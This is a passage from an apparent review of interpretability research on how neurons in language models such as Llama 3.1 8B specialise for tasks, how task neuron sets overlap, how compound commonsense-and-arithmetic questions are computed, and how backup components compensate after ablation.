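Huang and colleagues got much more stable results by averaging each neuron's attribution over a whole dataset. They kept the neurons whose scores were furthest from the mean, between 0.08% and 0.28% of the total. When they split GSM8K in half and located neurons in Llama 2 7B separately for each half, the two sets shared 96% of their neurons.

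They then compared different datasets. Their overlap measure divides the number of shared neurons by the size of each set and averages the two results:

$$O(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} + \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}\right)$$

| Datasets compared | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K and MetaMath, both mathematics | 92 |
| GSM8K and Emotion, which asks about the emotion in a text | 40 |
| GSM8K and IMDb, which asks whether film reviews are positive | 42 |
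| Emotion and IMDb | 43 |
| GSM8K and Code25K, which contains computer code | 15 |

Sets of this size would share about 0.2% of their neurons by chance. The 40% overlap between GSM8K and Emotion corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 24%, eight times the 3% that Han and colleagues found between domains. Disabling the GSM8K neurons also lowered accuracy on Emotion by 16 points, slightly more than the 14 points lost by disabling the Emotion neurons.

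But the shared neurons may handle the answer format rather than reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K and Emotion both require reading comprehension and multiple-choice skills. GSM8K normally asks for a number, so they probably added answer options. Llama 2 7B scored 0% on GSM8K before training. Training only the GSM8K neurons raised this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Training the Emotion neurons on Emotion data raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, almost as much. The model had probably learned to reply with an option rather than to solve mathematics problems.

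The low overlap between mathematics and code also contradicts both Armstrong and colleagues and Han and colleagues, who found high overlap. If the mathematics and sentiment questions had answer options and the code dataset did not, this difference in format would explain why mathematics shared many neurons with sentiment but few with code.

### Overlap and learning across tasks

If two tasks share neurons, training on one might improve the other. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, tested this on six classification tasks and six text-generation tasks. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's error, ignored the sign, and kept the top 10%.

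When Leng and Xiong disabled a classification task's neurons in a trained Llama 2 7B, accuracy on that task fell by an average of 11.7 points. Accuracy on the other classification tasks fell by 2.9 points, the same as when they disabled random neurons. The pattern was similar for writing tasks. Song and colleagues had disabled only 5% of neurons in a model of the same size and found large losses on unrelated tasks. The results may differ because Leng and Xiong first trained their model on the tasks, which may have made it less likely to stop following instructions when neurons were disabled.

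Leng and Xiong combined the neurons of three training tasks and compared them with the combined neurons of three test tasks. The Jaccard overlap was 21–22% when both groups were of the same type and 12–13% when one group was classification tasks and the other was writing tasks. Each task's set contained 10% of all neurons, so a combined set contains between 10%, if the three sets are identical, and 30%, if they share no neurons. Random sets of these sizes would have an overlap between 5% and 18%. Tasks of the same type therefore share more neurons than expected by chance, but the overlap between types could be entirely due to chance.

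Training more neurons improved performance on most of the test tasks and also increased the overlap. To separate the two effects, Leng and Xiong kept the number of trained neurons at 10% and varied how many of them came from the test tasks' sets:

| Training tasks and test tasks | Score with 10% from the test tasks' sets | Score with 100% from the test tasks' sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, then other classification | 80.2 | 82.2 |
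| Writing, then other writing | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Writing, then classification | 78.2 | 79.5 |

Greater neuron overlap between tasks consistently helped the model apply what it had learned to a new task, but only slightly. Without training, the model averaged 52.4% on the three classification test tasks. Training on the other classification tasks raised the average by 28 points at the lowest overlap, and greater overlap added only two more. Training on classification did not improve writing, however, even when the overlap was high.

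### A warning from the top 40%

*SelectInfer* shows how easily an overlap figure can mislead. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to run language models on small devices by loading and computing only the most useful neurons. They ranked the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B by activation for three tasks: answering physical commonsense questions, summarizing news articles, and translating from German. For each task, they kept the top 40% of neurons in every layer.

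They report an overlap of 68–72% between pairs of tasks as evidence that all tasks use a common core of neurons. They also report a cross-task overlap of 24–26% as evidence that each task has its own neurons. Both figures are for the top 40%, and the paper does not define overlap or explain why they differ. What the lower figure means depends on the formula:

| Number of shared neurons divided by | Overlap expected by chance | What 24–26% would mean |
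|---|---|---|
| Neurons in at least one set (Jaccard) | 25% | The tasks share as many neurons as random sets would |
| Neurons in one set | 40% | The tasks share fewer neurons than random sets would |
| All neurons in the layer | 16% | The tasks share 60–65% of their selected neurons, more than random sets would |

If Kabakibo and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, their figure is exactly what would be expected by chance and is not evidence of a relationship between the tasks. Under the last definition, the same figure would support the idea of a common core and nearly agree with their higher figure.

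The comparison within tasks does not resolve this. Groups of ten prompts from the same task overlapped by 59–70%, no more than the 68–72% between different tasks. The smaller groups probably gave noisier rankings, which would lower the overlap. The rankings were still useful, since loading the selected neurons usually preserved performance much better than loading random ones. But neither overlap figure can show how separate the tasks are without a definition of overlap and the level expected by chance.

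### Removing the neurons that all tasks share

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested directly how shared neurons affect the results. They used seven models and seven tasks: three on law, one on medicine, one on translation, GSM8K for mathematics and PIQA for physical commonsense. They scored each unit, which could be a feed-forward neuron or part of an attention layer, by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and kept the top 0.5% for each task.

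In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 units selected for each task were common to all seven tasks. GSM8K and PIQA therefore shared at least 37% of their units, a Jaccard overlap of at least 23%. Alazraki and colleagues found an overlap of 3% between arithmetic and commonsense in the same model. In GPT-OSS-20B, no unit was common to all seven tasks.

For most tasks, disabling the units selected for that task in Llama 3.1 8B also reduced accuracy on the other tasks to nearly zero. After Onami and colleagues removed the 2,055 common units from each set, disabling the rest lowered accuracy only on the task used to select them. The same happened in the other models that had shown widespread damage. The same model can therefore appear to have shared or separate neurons, depending on whether researchers leave out the common ones.

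However, the damage may not reflect a loss of reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on PIQA with all the selected units disabled. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would give 50%. The model had therefore probably stopped producing valid answers.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect overlap:

| Study | Selection measure | Share of neurons kept | Contrast | Parameters (billions) | Domains compared | Baseline | Overlap between domains or tasks |
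|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Attribution | 0.1% | A similar question with a different answer | 24–123 | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Shuffled domain labels | 3% (Jaccard) |
| Alazraki and colleagues | Attribution, favouring neurons that few questions share | Normally up to 20 neurons per question | Zero input score, then other questions | 4 and 8 | Arithmetic and commonsense | None reported | 3% and 9% (formula not stated) |
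| Armstrong and colleagues | Activation | 2% | Texts from three other fields | 1.5–7 | Subjects; languages and code | Random neurons | Up to 1.6% for subjects and 0.3% for languages and code (Jaccard) |
| Huang and colleagues | Attribution | 0.08–0.28% | Zero activation | 6–13 | Mathematics, code and sentiment | Random neurons | 13–43% (share of each set) |
| Leng and Xiong | Attribution | 10% | Zero activation | 7 | Classification and writing | Random neurons | 12–13% (Jaccard, combined sets) |
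| Kabakibo and colleagues | Activation | 40% | None | 3 | Commonsense questions, summaries and translation | None for overlap | 24–26% and 68–72% (not defined) |
| Onami and colleagues | Attribution | 0.5%, including attention units | Zero activation | About 4–20 | Law, medicine, mathematics, commonsense and translation | Random units | 0–37% common to all seven tasks |

Researchers have most thoroughly tested the effect of how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues increased the share of neurons selected from 0.05% to 5%, the overlap between domains roughly quadrupled, though the overlap expected by chance also rose, from 0.03% to 2.6%. Onami and colleagues found that disabling the top 1% of units reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every task, while disabling the top 0.3% caused task-specific damage for at least one task in five of the seven models. But within a single skill,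 selecting more neurons can reduce overlap, as Naganna and colleagues found for arithmetic in different formats.

How a study treats common neurons matters just as much. Onami and colleagues tested this by removing them, and Chen and colleagues by comparing QRNCA with and without its filters. Differences in this treatment probably explain much of the gap between the 3% in AgentCoMa and the minimum of 23% that Onami and colleagues found in the same model. The attention units could also explain some of the gap, since many of the highest-scoring units in that model were in the attention layers.

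In tests by Dai and colleagues, the neurons selected for different facts overlapped much more when they were chosen by activation instead of attribution. Activation can still find specialised neurons when the difference is large and lasts throughout a text, as the results for Chinese show. Nobody seems to have repeated Armstrong and colleagues' subject comparison using attribution while keeping everything else the same.

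Some of the disagreement is about how specific neurons must be to count as subject-specific. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing the neurons for a question on a school subject affected that question 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones. The corresponding ratio for Armstrong and colleagues' subject neurons was at least 3.9 in one model. These measures are not directly comparable, but both suggest partial specialisation. Chen and colleagues treated this as evidence of subject-specific neurons, whereas Armstrong and colleagues compared it with the much sharper separation between languages and concluded that there are no subject-specific neurons.

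Academic subjects also differ from types of reasoning. A physics exam might ask for a definition, a calculation or a prediction about a falling object, and each could need different neurons. Definitions in physics and biology could need many of the same neurons. Models could therefore have separate neurons for arithmetic and commonsense without having separate neurons for physics and biology. Sorting the same exam questions once by subject and once by type of reasoning would test this.

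The effect of the contrast is also unclear. Unlike minimal pairs, a comparison with zero does not exclude neurons that respond only to a question's format or wording. This could explain why Huang and colleagues found so much overlap between mathematics and sentiment, but no study has changed only the contrast.

Model size explains the disagreement less well. In the six models Han and colleagues studied, overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap between domains, with no clear trend from 24 to 123 billion parameters. AgentCoMa's low overlap between arithmetic and commonsense came from models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters. A model's ability may matter more than its size, since Han and colleagues found no clear separation between types of reasoning in GPT-2, which could not solve the tasks. Llama 2 7B solved none of the mathematics problems when Huang and colleagues located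 its "mathematics" neurons, so those neurons may have had little to do with mathematical reasoning.

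## Compound tasks in which both steps were traced

AgentCoMa's overlap figures do not reveal how a model gets from the first step of a compound question to the second. Other researchers have followed both steps inside a model, though never for a commonsense choice followed by arithmetic. Each of their tasks differs from the garage question in some way:

| Task | First step | Second step | Main difference from the garage question |
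|---|---|---|---|
| Name the month six months after August | Treat August as 8 | Add 6, then turn 14 into February | August has a fixed number, so there is nothing to choose, and the answer is a month |
| Name the capital of the state containing Dallas | Recall Texas | Recall Austin | Both steps recall a fact |
| Answer an exam question with some words in Morse code | Decode the words | Answer the question | The prompt contains the code, so decoding needs no outside knowledge |
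| Name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" | Recall John Lennon | Recall Yoko Ono | Both steps recall a fact |

### Adding months, weekdays and hours

The calendar task is the closest to AgentCoMa because it requires both everyday knowledge and addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Llama 3.1 8B, along with similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums up to 100 + 100. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, such as 12 months, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions.

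The researchers first looked for the place where the model combines the two inputs. They trained a search to find a set of at most 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream that carry one part of the calculation. To test the directions for the starting month, they copied the values along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April". The model should then answer December, two months after October.

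At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such swaps worked in over 90% of cases for both inputs in all three calendar tasks. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the researchers could now swap the result. The feed-forward part of layer 18 therefore does much of the adding.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector $d_i$ lies along the directions that carry the result:

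$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R\,d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $R$ projects a vector onto those directions, so $\omega_i$ runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.4, picked by eye, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons qualified for plain addition. Sixteen qualified for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

When a model works out which month is six months after August, the "six" reaches the last token at about layer 15, and August follows just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. The neurons there treat August as 8 and compute 6 + 8 = 14. Later layers turn 14 into February.

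The model represents the sum with repeating waves that have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a period $T$, the sum $s$ is a point on a circle at the angle $2\pi s/T$. With a period of 10, the number 14 is at 144°, the same place as 4, 24 and 34. With a period of 20, 14 is at 252°, which rules out 4 and 24, and the period of 50 rules out 34. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, one for each period. Within a cluster, each neuron adds an arrow of varying length to the circle, and together the arrows point to roughly the correct angle.

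The gated design helps the neurons combine the inputs. One neuron with a period of 5 has a high gate score when the starting hour is a multiple of five. Its input score responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Because the neuron multiplies the two scores, it responds to combinations such as six hours after 15:00. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the two scores this way in the hours task.

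Copying values between tasks confirmed that the model uses ordinary sums to answer month questions. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying in this direction gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

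This also showed that the model can get a calendar question wrong after doing the arithmetic correctly. It always answered correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. For "twenty months after October", it correctly computed 30 but failed to convert it to June. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its result into a plain sum still produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

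Feucht and colleagues then intervened on the 28 neurons. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with calendar questions limited to one cycle:

| Task | Normal | All other neurons in layer 18 set to zero | The 28 neurons set to zero | Signs of the 28 neurons reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
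| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Zeroing the 28 neurons did far more damage than zeroing the other 14,308 in the layer, so general disruption can't explain the losses. Accuracy stayed well above chance, which suggests that other layers also contribute to the sum.

Wording also had a large effect. Normal accuracy was 81% on the plain version of the question but 19% when the question asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The calculation was the same, so much of the difficulty was in turning the text into a sum.

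All 16 neurons found for the month questions are addition neurons, even though the questions also need calendar knowledge. This result was likely because the search covered only one layer and kept only neurons that write the result of the addition. A model can therefore perform both steps even when the neurons found overlap with those for only one. Because the answers are months, a shared number format cannot explain why these questions use addition neurons.

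Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February. They also could not explain how it numbers the weekdays, since one experiment worked best with Monday as 5 and another with Saturday as 0. They studied only this model.

### Neuron groups found without choosing a task

The researchers who found the 28 neurons started with tasks they had chosen. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead looked for neurons that often contribute to the same predictions across ten million varied texts, again in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored each neuron at the last token by taking the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the most likely next token.

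To check this score, the researchers applied it to the arithmetic and calendar questions. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A random 40 would include, on average, less than one of the 28 addition neurons. Simple attribution at the last token can therefore find the arithmetic neurons in a calendar question. Some of the neurons it missed may have little effect, since Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by the direction of their output.

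The method then grouped neurons that scored highly together and tested each group by ablation on new texts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes, after "an", words that start with a vowel. Removing this group changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 42 percentage points on average. Removing all the other neurons in the same layers, except four that are active on almost any text, changed it by only 8 points.

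Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others compensated. But removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text severely disrupted the predictions.

Two of the groups handle numbers in ordinary text. An eight-neuron addition group helps the model continue "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three". A multiplication group contributes to explicit products and to converting kilometres into miles. The conversion requires both a known conversion rate and arithmetic, but the study did not trace how the model recalls the rate.

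In 10.3% of the test texts, at least one group of neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Most of the classified groups had simple functions, such as handling common phrases (42%) or suppressing particular words (20%). Retrieval and computation together made up less than 4%. Commonsense choices may therefore depend on neurons that don't form small, stable groups. But the method could also have missed such groups because it examined only the last token, which the researchers warn excludes neurons that process information earlier in the text.

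### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also used in AgentCoMa's neuron analysis, answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their trace included earlier tokens. They made the model answer immediately, so it could not write "Texas" first.

Their attribution method found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the model's top predictions. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked 23 with a clear meaning and sorted them into six clusters:

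| Cluster | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | The word "state", or statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The question never mentions Texas, so the Texas neurons, in layers 6 and 21, represent the unstated middle step. To test the clusters, the researchers multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if that cluster identifies the state and other neurons look up its capital. Scaling changed the top answer for every cluster except the separate state cluster.

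The single neuron that switched answers from capitals to states belongs to the "say a capital" cluster. The researchers tested it on 50 similar questions, but reported whole-cluster results only for the Dallas question.

Selecting neurons by description makes it easy to find neurons that fit the expected steps, and the 23 selected this way are only 9% of those with a substantial effect. A description can also fail to mention what a neuron does. In the same model, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributes to sums ending in 7, but its description mentions years in texts about US presidents. Searching descriptions for "commonsense neurons" could miss relevant neurons in the same way.

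Still, the study shows that attribution can find neurons for an unstated middle step. Its method traces effects that pass through other neurons and treats the same neuron at different tokens as separate units. The garage question would be harder to trace because its middle step is a set of tools rather than one name.

### Decoding a question before answering it

In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the order of the steps in a different kind of compound task. They took existing exam questions, replaced some words with codes such as Morse, and included the code table in the prompt. With five words encoded, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 66% to 30%.

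To see when each step happens, the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into probabilities for the next token. The decoded words peaked in earlier layers than the answer, which suggests that the model decodes before it answers. The answer had a second peak in the last layers, close to that of the decoded words. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model combines the results of the two steps there.

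They then counted the neurons in each layer that were highly active on the code table or on the encoded words. Both counts rose in the first layers. After that, the count for the encoded words kept falling, while the count for the code table rose again before declining. They interpret this as the model first reading the question, then using the table to decode it, and finally turning to the answer.

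The neuron counts are weak evidence for this sequence. A neuron that responds to dots and dashes may play no part in decoding them, and the researchers did not disable any neurons to check. A score of 30% is also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the pattern may come mostly from failed attempts.

### When the first step finishes too late

A model has a fixed number of layers in which to choose the next token. If the first step finishes in a late layer, the computation may already be past the layers that could perform the second step. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed questions that the model could answer by a shortcut, such as answering "Yoko Ono" even when the prompt was only "The spouse of Imagine is".

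They compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately, the same kind of failure that the compositionality gap measures. To read an intermediate result, they copied the residual stream from one token and layer into a second prompt that made the model describe whatever the copied values represented. If the description named John Lennon, the model had completed the first step by that layer. These are the average layers at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

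| Stage | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The middle answer (John Lennon) appears at the end of "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information passes from there to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The final answer (Yoko Ono) appears at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, information tended to move on before the middle answer was ready. But the difference in the second row may be partly artificial. For correct answers, one of the tests required that blocking the information make the answer wrong, while for failures any change in the text was enough, which is easier to satisfy in an early layer. The middle answer came later in failures (first row) in only four of the six models, and in one of those by only 0.2 layers.

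Back-patching is a more direct test. The researchers copied the residual stream from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, so the model processed it again. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. In Llama 3 8B, it corrected 39% at the end of the first step and 47% at the last token. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The percentages therefore reflect the best choice of layers for each failure, and probably overstate how many failures were due to timing alone.

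*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports the timing explanation. When the model failed two-step questions, information about the middle answer reached the relevant neurons only in layers 28 to 31. The model then tended to give the middle answer as its final answer, the equivalent of replying "John Lennon". According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), other studies have found that later layers often fail to use a middle answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

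The steps do not always appear in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied chains of two to four facts. In four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was readable only from layer 5.6, at the end of the name that starts the chain. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select the relevant ones. They found no reversal in two-step questions, so the sequential account remains plausible for a task like AgentCoMa's.

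### What a reading at one token can miss

QRNCA scores neurons only where the model predicts the option letter, so it can miss a step completed earlier. In the "Imagine" question, the model completes the first step at the end of "Imagine", one token before the last. Biran and colleagues could read the answer to the first step at the last token in only 37% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers. The neurons that matter at the last token would mostly belong to the second step, even though the model performed both.

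AgentCoMa's comparison has the same problem. Choosing the tools is the final step in the commonsense sub-question, so some of the neurons involved should be active where QRNCA measures. In the compound question, the model has to choose the tools before it can add up their numbers, and may do so at an earlier token. The 3% overlap therefore comes from comparing neurons for choosing the tools with neurons found at a point where the model may already have chosen them.

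The order of the text also matters, because a model cannot use later words while it processes earlier ones. If the garage question lists the tools before stating that electrical items go in the cabinet, the model cannot apply the rule when it first reads "leaf blower". It has to do so at a later token, early enough for the addition neurons in layer 18 to use the result. Moving the rule to the start of the question would let the model apply it while reading each tool. If this raised accuracy on immediate answers, timing would probably be part of the problem.

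Timing is a less convincing explanation for the 35-point gap in Llama 3.1 8B's written answers, because once the model has written down which tools are electrical, it can use all its layers again for the addition. Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to improve accuracy far more than back-patching does. A late first step could explain the low overlap at the option letter without explaining most of the mistakes in written reasoning.

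Researchers could separate these possibilities by scoring neurons at every token of the compound question, as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas question. If the neurons that distinguish a leaf blower from a garden rake appeared at the tool names or the rule, and also mattered for the commonsense sub-question, the 3% would largely reflect which token positions QRNCA scored.

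## What an inactive set of neurons can show

Chen and colleagues found that different school subjects depend on different neurons. Alazraki and colleagues inferred that "a query combining domains should activate both corresponding regions". Only the arithmetic region seemed to be active on AgentCoMa's compound questions, so they concluded that the models had failed to use their commonsense neurons. Researchers could apply the same inference to any task that should use two sets of neurons. If only one set was active, they would conclude that the model did not do the part of the task that depends on the other.

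### What the inference assumes

The conclusion follows only if three assumptions hold:

- The compound question requires the same work as the separate questions that researchers used to find set B.
- The model can do that work only with the neurons in set B.
- The method would have selected those neurons if they had contributed.

All three are doubtful. The commonsense sub-question about the garage asks for a list of tools, but the compound question asks only for a total. A model could ignore the numbers of hammers and screwdrivers and add up the rest without listing the tools. Chen and colleagues used questions that each belong to one subject, so their evidence does not show which neurons a model uses when a question combines two.

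Other neurons may also be able to do what B does. When Han and colleagues held the neurons most important for physical reasoning in a model at their average activations, accuracy on other physical tasks fell by less than two points.

QRNCA relies on integrated gradients, which can rank important neurons too low. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed number when it computes gradients. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP accounted for the model's choice of verb with fewer neurons and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

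How far a missing set should change a researcher's mind depends on how often the set is missing when the model does perform the step:

$$\frac{P(\text{skipped}\mid\text{missing})}{P(\text{performed}\mid\text{missing})} = \frac{P(\text{skipped})}{P(\text{performed})} \times \frac{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{skipped})}{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{performed})}$$

Suppose the set is inactive in 95% of the cases where the model skips the commonsense step. A researcher initially thinks the model is equally likely to have skipped or performed the step. If the set is inactive in only 5% of the cases where the model performs the step, finding it inactive raises the probability that the model skipped the step from 50% to 95%. If it is inactive in 60% of those cases, the probability rises only to 61%.

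Researchers can estimate this last percentage from compound questions that the model answers correctly and whose answers are very hard to guess. The model must have performed the step somehow on those questions, so researchers can count how often the method fails to detect it.

### Four explanations and their predictions

If the commonsense neurons are missing from the map for a compound question, there are at least four possible explanations:

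- The model skipped the commonsense step.
- Other neurons performed it.
- The same neurons performed it at an earlier token than the one the researchers examined.
- Attention heads performed it, or a pattern spread over a very large number of neurons.

Three interventions on the missing neurons could help tell these apart. Researchers could ablate the neurons by setting them to their average activations, double their activations, or replace their activations with those from another question.

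The best source for the transplant depends on the model's answer. If the model correctly answers 5 to the garage question, the source could be a commonsense sub-question with a garden rake in place of the leaf blower, which would favour a total of 4. If the model wrongly answers 18, the source could be the original commonsense sub-question, on which it chose the right tools. These are the predictions for a correct answer, with interventions at the last token unless the table gives another position:

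| Explanation | Ablating | Boosting | Transplanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model skipped the step and reached 5 by luck or a shortcut | No change | No change | The answer may move towards 4, because no other choice of tools competes |
| Other neurons performed the step | No change at any token | Little change | Little change, because the other neurons still favour 5 |
| The same neurons performed it earlier | No change at the last token, but 5 becomes less likely after ablation at earlier tokens | Little change at the last token, but a possible effect at earlier ones | The answer moves towards 4 after a transplant at earlier tokens |
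| Attention heads or a distributed pattern performed it | Little change | Little change | Little change |

For a wrong answer of 18, the predictions are:

| Explanation | Ablating | Boosting | Transplanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model skipped the step | No change | Almost no change, because the activations are small | The answer moves towards 5 |
| Other neurons performed the step badly | No change | Little change | The answer moves towards 5 only if the right choice outweighs the wrong one |
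| The same neurons performed it earlier, but the result came too late or went unused | 5 becomes even less likely after ablation at earlier tokens | 5 may become more likely after boosting at earlier tokens | Little change at earlier tokens, where the activations are already right; possibly a correction at the last token |
| Attention heads or a distributed pattern failed | Little change | Little change | Little change, whereas copying the outputs of those heads would have more effect |

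Ablation alone cannot show whether a step was skipped or performed by other components. Transplants into failed questions are more informative, but if both questions are multiple-choice, their correct options should have different letters. If the correct option is C in both, the transplant might simply copy a preference for C.

As in Naganna and colleagues' copying experiment, a successful transplant could also repair an answer whatever caused the original mistake.

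### Backups that stay silent

Research on self-repair supports the explanation that other neurons did the work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated during factual recall, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages backups to develop.

Researchers know in detail which backups GPT-2 small uses for one task, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

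A backup can be invisible while the main components work. Suppose that a model's support for the right answer is

$$y = a + (1-a)\,b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two components and both normally equal 1. Then $y = 1$. Setting $b$ to zero changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is also zero, so $b$ looks irrelevant. Setting only $a$ to zero changes nothing either, because $b$ takes over. Setting both to zero reduces $y$ to 0.

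Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on a component's activation, gradient or individual ablation in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures how much a component's effect grows after the main components are removed. It ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model.

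They also tested whether the backups sustain the behaviour. After removing the three main heads, they took the eight heads that their method ranked highest and fixed their outputs at the original values, so that these heads could not compensate. The preference for "Mary" fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads instead. Researchers could run the same test on the garage question. If the answer survives ablation of the commonsense neurons but fails once likely backups can't compensate, the commonsense neurons were not idle.

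Neurons also contribute to self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that after single attention heads were ablated, around 40% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer changed their direct effect on the answer, many only slightly. Such small, widespread changes would make the backup for a commonsense step hard to find with a method that keeps 20 neurons.

But some tasks seem to have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive, an everyday distinction like whether a tool is electrical. The researchers removed the connections they had found, searched again with the same method, and found no small set of replacement connections in any of four models. They could not rule out a backup spread over many connections.

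### Compensation or constant opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give a different account of self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that many apparent backups oppose the main component all the time, rather than switching on after an ablation, and that ablating the main component releases this opposition.

They tested this by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron was responsible for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the activations of such neurons in small steps and measured how the contributions $E$ of other components changed:

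$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the main neuron's normal activation, $-1$ is its activation on the matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it becomes more helpful as the main neuron's signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the proportion may not apply to a whole model.

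The same scale shows why different ablations give different results. If $m$ is the average of the main neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the normal one, setting the neuron to $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting the activation to 2 gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the information about the verdict. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as far as the false statement would. Zero ablation may therefore reverse a signal that researchers meant to remove.

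Gong and colleagues' proof concerns completely dormant components, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found many that are active but unhelpful. Attribution in the intact model could reveal these active counterweights if researchers kept negative scores, but it could not reveal a fully dormant backup. Both kinds may exist, since the evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task and one token.

### Work done by attention or by many neurons

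A map of neurons omits what the attention layers do, which can influence the answer a model prefers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied questions on which adding a negation changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 12B, replacing the outputs of five attention heads with their outputs from the question without the negation moved the model's preference 21% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 2% for random heads. In the 4B version, the figures were 30% and 12%.

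According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in the middle layers builds a representation of the negated concept, which feed-forward layers then seem to turn into an answer. A neuron map could show the second step but miss the first. Similarly, a model might use attention to pick out the electrical tools and then use ordinary arithmetic neurons to count them.

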